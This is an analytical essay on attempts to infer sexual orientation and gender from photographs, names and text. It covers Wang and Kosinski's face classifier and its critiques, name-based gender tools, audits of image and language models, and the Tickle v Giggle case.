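A gender classifier estimates something people think they can see in a face. Sexual orientation is harder to see, and people who guess it from photographs usually do only slightly better than chance. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the study that Wu and colleagues cited, in which software guessed who was gay more accurately than people did.

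### Wang and Kosinski's classifier

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 profile pictures of white Americans from a dating website and used the sex of the partner each person was looking for as ground truth. About half the pictures showed people looking for a partner of their own sex. This ground truth is better than that of most face datasets because no annotator had to guess, but it is still narrow. The study left out bisexual people, and Sandelson (2018) points out that it never defines sexual orientation and treats it as fixed. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, objects that the study also assumes people's sexual identity matches their sexual activity.

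Wang and Kosinski cropped each picture to the face and put it through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. The network turns a face into about 4,000 numbers, which should stay similar across different pictures of the same person. They then fitted a regression, which gives each number *x* a weight *w* and converts the total into a probability *p* that the person is gay:

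*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

None of the numbers corresponds to a simple feature such as jaw width, so the weights don't show which features the classifier relies on. The classifier used one regression for men and another for women, so anyone using it on a stranger would first have to decide the stranger's gender. If they got that wrong, they would apply the wrong regression.

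Finally, Wang and Kosinski tested the classifier on people whose pictures they had held back.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges, one picture | 61% | 54% |
| Classifier, one picture | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five pictures | 91% | 83% |

These percentages are AUC (area under the curve) scores, not the share of people the classifier labelled correctly. The score of 81 per cent means that when one gay man and one straight man are picked at random, the classifier gives the gay man the higher probability of being gay 81 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

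To see what the classifier had learned, Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces it rated most and least likely to be gay. The gay male composite had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the straight male one. The lesbian composite had a larger jaw, a smaller forehead, less eye make-up and a higher neckline than the straight female one. The straight male and lesbian composites also had a shadow across the forehead from baseball caps.

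According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024), the researchers trained a second network to tell men from women and used its probability of "female" as a femininity score. Gay men scored as more feminine than straight men, and lesbians as more masculine than straight women. But gender classifiers can respond to grooming, so the score doesn't measure bone structure alone.

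### Prenatal hormones and sexual inversion

Wang and Kosinski explained these differences with the prenatal hormone theory. Androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, promote typically male development in a fetus. According to the theory, male fetuses that get too little androgen are more likely to become gay men, and female fetuses that get too much are more likely to become lesbians. Because androgens also shape the face, gay people's faces should be slightly "gender-atypical" on average.

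An early version of the paper said that the results "provide strong support" for this theory, according to The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*. Kosinski and Wang later retreated from this claim. In *Author Note*, a set of replies to critics last updated in March 2022, they write that they never designed the study to explore where orientation comes from. They now argue that the classifier's results are more believable because the theory predicts them. But much the same composites would appear if gay men and lesbians simply groomed and photographed themselves differently, so the theory's prediction is not a good argument for the classifier.

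In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell write that the hormone explanation echoes the nineteenth-century theory of sexual inversion. In *Aesthetic as genetic*, Vasilovsky (2018) finds that researchers studying "gaydar", the supposed ability to spot gay people, usually attribute their results to "gender inverted" facial structure.

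| Premise | Sexual inversion | Wang and Kosinski's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desire for men is a female trait, and desire for women a male one | Yes | Yes, same-sex desire is a "gender-atypical" preference |
| What gay people share with the other sex | A mind, soul or nature | Some effects of androgen levels before birth |
| Desire is inborn | Usually | Largely |
| Other traits of the other sex come with it | Yes, in character and sometimes in build | Yes, on average, in the face, grooming and behaviour |
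| Masculine gay men and feminine lesbians | Awkward exceptions or milder cases | Ordinary variation around an average |

The first premise depends partly on how attraction is described. A gay man's desire can count as female-typical because most people who are attracted to men are women. But he is also attracted to his own sex, and most women are not attracted to theirs.

The last row shows the biggest difference. Freud could object to inversion theory by pointing to masculine men who desired men, but such men don't refute a claim about averages. Kosinski and Wang say they know many very masculine gay men, just as they know many very old men even though women tend to live longer. The hormone theory also involves a physical cause that researchers could in principle measure, but Wang and Kosinski had no data on anyone's hormones, before or after birth.

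### Is there a signal at all?

People arguing about this study often confuse three questions: whether photographs contain information about sexual orientation, why they contain it, and whether it is really information about gender expression. There is good evidence that some photographs contain information about orientation.

Leuner's master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study* (2019), repeated the experiment with 20,910 new dating photographs of people from many countries. With one picture per person, the AUC was 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. With three pictures, it rose to 78 per cent for men and 88 per cent for women. The method therefore worked on new data, but it did better on women than on men, the reverse of the original result.

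Leuner suggests that the reversal may have occurred because the data included some straight transgender women. Bea, the trans woman attracted to men in the earlier example, would have been in the "straight female" class. If the classifier could easily recognise trans women, some of its apparent accuracy in distinguishing lesbians from straight women came from distinguishing transgender women from cisgender women. Leuner doesn't report how many trans women were in the data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

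The original data may have a more serious problem. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman (2024) published a document from an anonymous psychologist's collaborator, who had rerun the study's shared code. Wang and Kosinski had trimmed their sample to balance ages and group sizes. The collaborator shuffled the data five million times and repeated the trimming each time. At least 3,760 lesbians always remained, but the published paper reported 3,441. After one shuffle of a later version of the data, every AUC was below 57 per cent.

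The collaborator concluded that someone had sorted the data by hand. Gelman, who had not run the code, thought there might be another explanation. The shared files also contain noise added to protect people's privacy, though that shouldn't make a score of 81 fall below 57. If the shuffle had accidentally separated the faces from their labels, the score would also be near chance. Until someone checks this, the original percentages deserve less trust than Leuner's, but the evidence for a signal doesn't depend on them.

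There is much less evidence of a signal in photographs that people don't choose themselves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an early study in which people identified gay men with about 58 per cent accuracy from Facebook pictures the men had posted themselves. With pictures that friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52 per cent. Wang and Kosinski tested their classifier on Facebook pictures of about 900 gay men, and it worked less well than on pictures from the dating site. They had chosen men who had liked at least two pages such as "Gay and fabulous", so these men were already telling people they were gay.

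### Make-up, beards and camera angles

To find out what the signal might be, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Men attracted only to women were 35 per cent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75 per cent more likely if they were under 31. The difference disappeared among men in their forties. This pattern fits changing fashions better than a lasting effect of hormones on hair growth.

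Wang and Kosinski had also suggested that testosterone might explain why straight men's faces looked darker. In the survey, straight men were slightly more likely to say they had a tan, but they were also 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors.

The survey answers predicted orientation nearly as well as the face classifier did. A program compared one lesbian with one straight woman and guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, choosing at random if both or neither did. It was right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70 per cent. The classifier reached 71 per cent with one picture of each woman. Height, which does not depend on grooming, gave only 51 per cent.

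This shows that presentation could explain the result in women, but it doesn't establish that it does, because two methods can reach the same score using different information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no comparable figure for men, for whom Wang and Kosinski's classifier scored ten points higher than for women.

Kosinski and Wang reply that the network they used, VGG-Face, focused on fixed facial features because it was originally trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. They add that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC of over 70 per cent for men and over 60 per cent for women. But a beard or the camera angle can change the outline. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, which are the differences between the straight and gay male composites. Such factors can also affect VGG-Face's output. In one experiment,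 a classifier that used only this output identified without error which of 576 pictures showed a head turned to the right.

Leuner tested several of these explanations. Balancing the men so that equal numbers in each group had facial hair barely changed the score, and balancing them for glasses also made little difference. The vertical camera angle correlated with orientation at only 0.10 in women and 0.03 in men. But Leuner had already excluded pictures taken from more than ten degrees above or below, so the test couldn't detect an effect of steeper angles.

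In one experiment, Leuner reduced each face to a grid of five by five coloured pixels. A classifier that used only these pixels scored 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women, about the same as one that used the positions of the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. Because 25 pixels are too few to measure a jaw, the classifier must have used brightness and colour, which could come from skin, make-up, lighting, photo filters or the camera. The outline of the face, one of the best predictors in the original study, was among the worst in Leuner's.

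None of this rules out a small biological difference in face shape, but most of the result can be explained without one. Andrews, Smart and Birhane argue more generally that almost any large dataset contains patterns, and that a classifier's accuracy shows only that it has found one. To say what the pattern means, researchers need evidence of construct validity, which is evidence that they have measured what they claim to measure.

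Their clearest example is a classifier that supposedly detected autism, among other "abnormalities", from faces. All the sample pictures labelled "autism" appeared to show people with chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome, so the classifier could have been very accurate at recognising Down syndrome and still useless for detecting autism.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane place Wang and Kosinski in a revival of physiognomy, which they call pseudoscience. That word fits the inference from the classifier's accuracy to a hormonal explanation better than it fits the accuracy itself, which Leuner reproduced. Andrews and colleagues also claim that such classifiers merely predict a labeller's judgment, but this objection is weak here because the people in the photographs supplied their own labels. Still, Wang and Kosinski invite the comparison with physiognomy by writing that modern science supports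 physiognomists' main claim, that the face displays character to some extent.

Their best reply is that a classifier that could detect sexual orientation would still threaten gay people's privacy even if every difference came from grooming rather than biology, because many grooming choices are unconscious and hard to change.

### Orientation or gender expression?

If the classifier mainly detected gender expression, it would misjudge Carla, the feminine lesbian, and Ana, the masculine straight woman. In-Mind's *Straight talk about gaydar* reports that people tend to make this mistake, taking feminine-looking men for gay and masculine-looking women for lesbians. *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (2015) proposes that "gaydar" is just another name for stereotyping.

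Some of the signal is clearly gender expression. Eye make-up, facial hair, necklines and baseball caps all differed in the direction inversion theory predicts. In Leuner's composites, gay men smiled more than straight men and straight women smiled slightly more than lesbians, which fits the same pattern.

In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, both men attracted to men and women attracted to women wore glasses more than their straight counterparts. Gender atypicality can't explain both differences, because if wearing glasses were a feminine habit, it would be atypical for the men but typical for the women. Both groups also said more often that they liked how they looked in glasses, so this may be a shared style that has little to do with masculinity or femininity.

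Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, argue that "gaydar" originally described a social practice in which gay people used clothes, voice, posture and conversation to recognise one another while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. Researchers who crop pictures to the face remove most of these signals and then treat what remains as a natural property of gay people. Gelman and colleagues add that gender atypicality is related to sexual orientation but distinct from it.

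It is therefore unknown how much of the score comes from gender expression. A direct test would compare gay and straight people whom viewers rated as equally masculine or feminine. If the classifier could still distinguish them, it would be using something other than gender expression. Leuner took a small step towards such a test by balancing for facial hair, but none of these studies balanced women for make-up.

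### If 70 men in 1,000 are gay

About half the people in Wang and Kosinski's sample were gay, far more than in almost any real population. Suppose 70 of 1,000 men are gay, and a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of the gay men and 80 per cent of the straight men.

| | Flagged as gay | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gay men | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Straight men | 186 | 744 | 930 |
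| All men | 242 | 758 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 242 flagged men, or 23 per cent, are gay. The test makes the same rate of mistakes in both groups, but there are many more straight men to make mistakes about. Gelman and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is the share of people who are gay, α the share of gay people the test gets right and β the share of straight people it gets right, the share of flagged people who are gay is

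*p*α / [*p*α + (1 − *p*)(1 − β)]

In their own example, 4 per cent of people are gay and the test correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group, but only 27 per cent of the people it flags as gay are gay.

The 80 per cent test is also more accurate than the classifier with one picture, even though the classifier's AUC is 81 per cent. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to classifying about 73 per cent of each group correctly. About 17 per cent of the men flagged as gay would then be gay.

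Kosinski and Wang answer that a user can flag fewer people by choosing a stricter cut-off, since their classifier gives each man a probability. They describe 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, rated with an AUC of 91 per cent, which the classifier achieved with five pictures of each man.

| Men with the highest scores | Gay men among them | Share who are gay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% |
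| Top 10 | 9 | 90% |

This is a good argument that the classifier could do harm despite low base rates. A stricter cut-off would miss 61 of the 70 gay men, but that wouldn't matter to someone who wanted to blackmail a few people. But the figures assume that the classifier works as well on the 1,000 men as it did on dating photographs. It probably wouldn't if the men weren't trying to attract a partner when they posed.

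### Asking a model to make someone look gay

General-purpose AI models can also depict sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two image models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini. They used 1,002 AI-generated faces because they thought altering real people's pictures in this way on a large scale would be unethical.

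The researchers first asked both models to judge 150 of the faces. When asked whether a person was gay or straight, both models refused every time, typically replying that a photograph can't show this. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92 per cent of the time and OpenAI's model 91 per cent.

The researchers then asked the models to edit each face to look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and also gay or straight, for eight versions per face. In a pilot, the models had sometimes added a romantic partner, a rainbow pin or a flag, so the final request ruled out extra people and symbols. The researchers counted a refusal only after five tries. Gemini refused five of 8,016 requests, while OpenAI's model refused about 24 per cent. OpenAI's model refused requests for "gay" versions more often than "straight" ones, and sometimes refused a request that it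 accepted on another try.

A model that accepted both requests could still have drawn the same kind of face for each. To check, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. They also split each group in half and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart, which should be impossible if the method is sound.

| Pictures compared | Gemini | OpenAI's model |
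| --- | --- | --- |
| "Gay" and "straight" | 83–84% | 87–88% |
| Two halves of the "gay" group | 50–53% | 50–52% |
| Two halves of the "straight" group | 50–52% | 51% |

The models evidently drew two different kinds of face. Accuracy was still 85 per cent when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, so the background wasn't responsible. Expression was part of the difference. In a sample from OpenAI's model, the people in the "gay" pictures had wider and more open mouths, and accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers kept only neutral expressions.

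Unlike Wang and Kosinski's percentages, these measure how often the classifiers recovered the word used in the request, and the people in the pictures don't exist. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show what gay people look like. Some difference between the faces was also almost inevitable, because a model that drew identical faces would not have followed the instruction. The test shows that each model draws "gay" and "straight" faces in fairly consistent, distinct ways, even without a flag in the picture.

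### Hair, jobs and a missing measurement

Datta and colleagues also estimated how much their classifier relied on each part of the face. Hair accounted for about 49 per cent of the total in faces that looked female, but only 22 to 27 per cent in faces that looked male. They connect this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. This is plausible, but they didn't measure hair length. Women's hair may also have counted for more simply because it filled more of the picture.

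The stereotypes were clearer in written descriptions. The researchers showed the edited pictures to the models without explaining the edits and asked for a short character sketch of each person. In about 28,000 sketches, jobs in fashion, theatre and clothing were more common for "gay" pictures, and soccer was more common for "straight" ones. Men in "gay" pictures were especially likely to be described as jewellery designers or fashion stylists, while women in "straight" pictures were more likely to be described as nurses. Even models that would not say whether someone was gay gave stereotypically gay jobs to people in "gay" pictures more often.

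Datta and colleagues did not directly measure whether the models made "gay" men more feminine and "gay" women more masculine, as inversion theory would suggest. A fashion stylist need not have a feminine face, and a wide smile or a new hairstyle could separate the pictures without changing how masculine anyone looked. A simple first test would be to run a gender classifier on both versions of each face. If the "gay" men scored closer to "female" than the "straight" versions of the same men, and the "gay" women closer to "male", the models would be reproducing inversion theory in their pictures.

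The study has other limits. It used only the terms "gay" and "straight", with "gay" including lesbians, so it can't show how the models depict bisexual people. Most of the faces were artificial, although refusal rates were similar for 100 real ones, at 2.75 per cent for Gemini and 21.25 per cent for OpenAI's model.

There is little evidence about newer models. Datta and colleagues ran their main tests between December 2025 and January 2026. They informally repeated some of the edits as late as August 2026 and got consistent results, but they used the same two models. They also tested Qwen, an image model that anyone can download. It refused nothing, and classifiers told its "gay" and "straight" pictures apart with 84 to 90 per cent accuracy. In March 2026 the web version of Gemini still accepted such requests, while OpenAI's did not.

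There appears to be no published test of either company's later image models. Datta and colleagues expect that some may refuse. A refusal wouldn't show that the stereotype was gone, since both 2025 models refused to judge a single face but still drew "gay" and "straight" people differently.

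## Inferring gender and sexuality from names and text

Many databases record people's names but not their photographs. Researchers who want to compare how women and men fare in hiring or publishing often run the names through a tool such as Genderize.io, a web service that looks up each first name in a table and returns the share of people with that name who are women or men. *The gender gap in science*, which used the service to study scientific authors, reports that 7 per cent of the people called Chris in the table and 59 per cent of those called Robin were women.

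### The best possible guess

Let *p* be the share of a name's bearers who are women, and leave non-binary people aside for the moment. A tool that labels every bearer "female" is right for a share *p* of them, and one that labels every bearer "male" is right for 1 − *p*. If the tool labels a random share *r* of them "female" and the rest "male", it is right for

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

If a share *p* of the people with a given name are female, the expected accuracy of any rule that labels them female or male from the name alone is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. The best rule is therefore to give everyone with that name the majority label. If 70 per cent of them are female, this rule still mislabels 30 of every 100, and better software can't reduce that error because the name contains no other information to use.

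Extra information changes *p* but doesn't remove the limit. It helps to know the country, because Kim is usually a man's name in Denmark and a woman's in the United States. It also helps to know the group. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie, a name whose bearers are 77 per cent women. They also note that women make up 83 per cent of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33 per cent of its section on mathematical sociology. The tool would return 77 per cent for a Leslie in either section. If that figure comes from a population that is half women, and the sociologists' names are otherwise typical, the probability that a Leslie is a woman is about 94 per cent in the first section and about 62 per cent in the second.

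Researchers often drop the most ambiguous names. *The gender gap in science* kept only names that were at least 95 per cent male or female, which removed 3.7 million author records and left 35.5 million. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* set the cut-off at 90 per cent and called the names below it "unisex".

### What the table records

Some name tables come from birth registers, such as the US Social Security Administration's baby names data, and so record sex assigned at birth. According to *The gender gap in science*, Genderize.io's table came from trawling social media sites, so it presumably reflects what people wrote or showed about themselves online. The output is usually called "gender" in both cases. Using a birth register adds substitution to proxy inference, because the tool guesses a stranger's gender from the registered sex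 of other people with the same name.

The guess can still be right for a trans person. If Bea, the trans woman in the earlier example, publishes under a woman's name she chose, a table of births will return "female", which matches her gender but not her registered sex. It will return "male" for her older articles, which carry the name her parents gave her. A researcher would then have two labels for one author, with no explanation in the column.

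Lockhart and colleagues conclude that the tools measure a cultural consensus about names. Sometimes researchers want to measure that consensus. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four language models to name imaginary people in various jobs, then looked up the names' genders with such tools. Like the figures in generated images, these people have no gender identity that the tools could get wrong. But Genderize.io and a rival tool disagreed on 13 per cent of the Persian names and 3 per cent of the English ones.

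### Asking 19,924 scholars

Most tests of these tools have compared their labels with human guesses. Lockhart and colleagues instead emailed people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 of them answered questions about themselves, including their current gender and whether they were transgender. The researchers then ran the respondents' names through four gender tools. Genderize.io, the most popular, was wrong for 4.6 per cent of the people it labelled, but the errors were spread very unevenly among them.

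| Group | Mislabelled by Genderize.io |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

Every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents because its only labels were male and female. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) reports the same problem with four name-based tools and a census of computer science faculty.

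The 57 per cent error rate for transgender people mostly reflects errors on non-binary people, who were about half of the trans respondents but accounted for 92 per cent of the errors in that group. The error rate for trans men and trans women was roughly one in ten, though this is based on fewer than fifty people. The main fault was therefore the lack of a non-binary category, and giving only the 57 per cent figure would suggest that the tools usually fail for people like Bea.

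The errors for Chinese women have a different cause. Two names that sound different in Mandarin, one masculine and one feminine, can both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet. English-language databases drop the characters and tones that would distinguish them, so a larger table of Latin spellings wouldn't help.

### When a language model answers "Unknown"

Researchers have begun to replace the tables with language models. For *Science under Threat?* (2026), an economics paper, the researchers gave a model authors' names and allowed five answers: "male", "mostly male", "mostly female", "female" and "impossible to know". They then merged "mostly female" with "female" and "mostly male" with "male", and treated "impossible to know" as missing, so the final data didn't show which classifications were uncertain.

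Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested what happens when a model often declines to answer. They took 10,000 Chinese given names, written in the Latin alphabet, from a table of about 30 million company shareholders that recorded how many men and women had each name. They deliberately included many ambiguous names. The highest possible accuracy for individual people was 79.7 per cent, which is the average, across names, of the share of people with the name who were of its more common gender.

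| Tool | Names labelled | Labels that matched the majority gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered "Unknown" for 91.8 per cent of the names. Its score was much better than Genderize.io's, but the whole lead came from which names it labelled. On the 735 names that both labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini, by contrast, still led Genderize.io by about seven points on the names both labelled.

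Declining to guess is reasonable when a name is ambiguous, and it spares some people a wrong label. The trade-off between accuracy and the number of names labelled is older than language models. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* found that three services could get more than 98 per cent of their labels right if they left up to a quarter of the names unlabelled.

But refusing to label ambiguous names can bias a study even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose a field has 100 women, half with clearly female names and half with ambiguous ones. Those with clear names have published 12 articles each and the others 8, perhaps because many of them work in countries with less research money. The men have published 12 each, whatever their names. The true gap between the average man and the average woman is two articles, but a study using a tool that labels only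 the clear names, all correctly, would find no gap.

Pipal and colleagues measured this effect for race and age, not for gender. In a sample of North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, the white voters were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters. With Haiku's labels, the gap was 6.0 years too large, and 4.4 of those years came from voters it had left unlabelled, because it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. When the researchers filled the blanks with another tool's labels, the error in the age gap almost disappeared, but the error in a comparison of party registration grew. Filling the blanks therefore replaces one source of bias with another, and which is worse depends on the research question.

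Missing gender labels are also unevenly spread across countries. In *Inferring gender from first names*, a study of cancer researchers, 45.6 per cent of the authors whose gender could not be determined had affiliations in countries or territories such as South Korea and China, compared with 3.4 per cent of those whose gender could be determined.

For many ordinary samples, the choice of tool hardly matters. Pipal and colleagues tested tools on 300 political scientists whose gender an assistant had coded from public profiles. Every tool agreed with the assistant on at least 97 per cent of the people the tool labelled.

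### What people write and like

Social media companies can infer gender from what users write as well as from their names. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a text classifier trained on an online message board about AIDS, where women used words such as "bless" and "scary" about twice as often as men. A simple classifier that starts from even odds would double the odds of "female" for each such word. It would therefore give a man who writes "bless" and "scary" four-to-one odds of being female, or a probability of 80 per cent. The classifier measures writing style, which is closer to gender expression than to gender identity.

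The same article cites a 2013 study, co-written by Michal Kosinski, that predicted gender and homosexuality from Facebook likes. Its AUC scores were 93 per cent for gender, 88 per cent for homosexuality in men and 75 per cent for homosexuality in women. The percentages in his later study of faces are also AUC scores.

If gay men like or write some of the same things as women, a gender classifier may label more of them female. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues state that this often happened on Twitter, which inferred its users' gender to choose advertisements. In their pilot survey, Twitter's label was wrong for nearly 20 per cent of respondents, based on the gender they reported.

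*Gendering algorithms in social media*, a companion paper on the same 109 people, reports that Twitter had misgendered 25 per cent of the gay men, 16 per cent of the straight women and 8 per cent of the straight men. One would expect this pattern if orientation influenced the gender label, and it resembles the theory of sexual inversion. A general tendency to guess "female" can't easily explain it, since straight men were misgendered least often.

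Yet the companion paper describes misgendering and orientation as "not apparently correlated", and the sample is too small to settle the matter. Even if half the respondents had been men, split evenly between gay and straight, the percentages would mean about seven gay men and two straight men, a difference that chance could easily produce. A convincing test would need a sample closer in size to that of *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,523 people about misgendering on X (formerly Twitter).

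Names should carry less information about orientation than posts do, because parents usually choose them before the child's orientation is known. Lockhart and colleagues still found that Genderize.io misgendered sexual minorities more often than straight people. Much of this difference arises because the tool has no non-binary category. Of the gay people it misgendered, 52 per cent were non-binary, so it would have been wrong about them whatever their orientation. Nobody appears to have checked how many of Twitter's errors had the same cause.

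### Large models and undisclosed traits

A general-purpose model can combine posts with images. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used AI to invent more than 500 social media users, with posts and images, and asked six models to infer 12 private attributes, including "sex". Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average score for sex was 18.5 with text alone and 92.9 with images.

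Li and colleagues attribute the rise to images providing "undeniable visual evidence of gender". The field is called "sex", so their explanation substitutes gender for sex. The images are evidence of neither, because a model only recovered a word from a picture that another model had drawn to fit it, as in the study of "gay" and "straight" faces. The audit shows that the models agree on what "male" and "female" people look like. It can't show how they would label a real woman such as Ana, whose masculine appearance might mislead them.

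The average text score of 18.5 is also odd, because a model that guessed between two sexes at random would score about 50. This suggests that the models often gave no usable answer. If so, the images may have made them answer more often as well as more accurately, and the rise from 18.5 to 92.9 would combine both effects.

People can also tell a model how to refer to them. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, gave five models a person's pronouns and asked them to fill the gap in a sentence. Models in an earlier version of the test scored only 7.6 per cent on neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored above 90 per cent on every set of pronouns without seeing any examples. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.2 per cent on "vi", but improved to 85.8 per cent after seeing a few examples.

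Tang and colleagues then reversed the task. They gave the models sentences with a name and a pronoun and asked whether the person was male, female or non-binary, based on the pronoun. When a person with a typically female name was called "he", Claude 4 Sonnet chose "male" only 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.2 per cent for GPT-4o. A model that gives the name more weight than the pronoun makes the same mistake as a table that assigns gender by name, even though the sentence provides better evidence. However, the scoring itself assumes that everyone called "xe" is non-binary.

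Models sometimes assign users a sexual orientation they never mentioned. Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, took 50 real questions from a mental health website and put each to ChatGPT in three versions: the original, one that began by stating that the writer was straight, and one that disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity. They ran each version three times. In one of the original questions, a woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication might be causing them. ChatGPT replied that being bisexual isn't something that needs to "stop". She hadn't mentioned her orientation, and the reply treated her urgent medical question as one about sexuality.

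This happened with one original question in 50, so it is evidence that such an error can occur, but not that it is common. It may not have been an inference. The researchers also wrote a version of each question that disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity, and a reply to one of those could have been pasted into the wrong cell. The app's memory of another chat could also have influenced the reply.

The difference between the LGBTQIA+ and straight versions is better supported. ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity in response to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and two of the straight ones. The researchers judged mentioning identity unnecessary in nine LGBTQIA+ cases, as when ChatGPT told a gay man who could no longer laugh that many gay men use humour as a shield. But the LGBTQIA+ group pooled gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer and transgender writers, so the totals, like those of the pooled benchmarks,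 can't be used to separate gender from orientation.

### Measuring gaps that nobody recorded

The best argument for tools that infer gender from names is that there would often be no data without them. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* accepts that asking people is the most valid way to learn their gender, but it covers too many researchers to survey, and employers' records are rarely open or linked to publications. It therefore infers gender from names, states that this does not establish gender identity, and uses the results to describe whole research communities.

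Totals can be much more accurate than the labels behind them. If 100 people are called Leslie and the table fits them, adding up the probabilities gives 77 women, which is right, whereas labelling each person gives 100. Researchers can also correct a count made from labels. Suppose a tool mislabels a share *a* of women and a share *b* of men. If *w* is the true share of women and the tool labels everyone, the share it calls female is

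*q* = *w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)*b*, so *w* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Lockhart and colleagues' figures imply error rates of roughly 7 per cent for women and 2 per cent for men. At those rates, a field that is 40 per cent women would appear to be 38.4 per cent women. The formula corrects this to 40 per cent, but it needs error rates from the same population, and the rate for Chinese women would be far higher. Someone therefore has to survey at least a sample of the people concerned. The correction also leaves out non-binary people, and no formula can recover their number from a table with no count of them.

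Lockhart and colleagues would accept such totals if researchers check them this way. They warn against using the labels to explain differences between individuals, because the errors are related to nationality, disability and sexuality. They also accept name tools in studies of how other people perceive a name. If a reviewer sees only "Leslie" on a manuscript, the relevant fact is whether the reviewer thinks Leslie is a woman. *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* is stricter, arguing that gender-inclusive studies of publications must stop using names and photographs as proxies. That would protect non-binary authors from inevitable misclassification, but it would end most large studies of the gap between men and women, which the tools can measure fairly well in some populations.

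Measurement can also change whom people help. Some scientists now publish citation diversity statements, which report the estimated gender balance of the authors they cite. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 papers that had such statements with 432 similar papers that did not. Clearly female names made up 30.8 per cent of citations in the papers with statements and 23.8 per cent in those without. The share of male names hardly differed, but the share of names whose gender the tool couldn't determine was 8.6 percentage points lower in the papers with statements.

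Some of the people with those unreadable names must be women, so nobody knows whether the true share of women rose, or by how much. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gave clearer evidence. They asked 750 Americans to choose scholars for an advertising campaign, told some of them what percentage of their choices were women, and let everyone choose one more. The feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8 to 21.1 per cent. The share who picked a woman from an Eastern country went from 8.2 to 10.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, Chinese and South Korean participants also responded mainly by choosing Western women.

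## Decisions based on these labels, and the law

Authors seldom find out when a name tool mislabels them. But Roxanne Tickle, an Australian transgender woman, found she could no longer post on Giggle, a social media app for women, and so discovered that someone had taken her for a man.

### Tickle v Giggle

Sall Grover founded Giggle as what she called an online women's refuge. Applicants had to upload a selfie. Software from Kairos classified the face by gender, supposedly with 94 per cent accuracy, and admitted the people it labelled female. Grover, her mother and a friend then checked the admitted selfies for men the software had let in by mistake. By Grover's account, between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day. If 5,000 men had applied in one day, a 6 per cent error rate would have let in 300 of them.

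Tickle had surgery and has a birth certificate that records her sex as female. Justice Robert Bromwich found in *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2024) that the software admitted her in February 2021. Several months later, probably in September, Grover looked at the same selfie, took it for a picture of a man and blocked the account.

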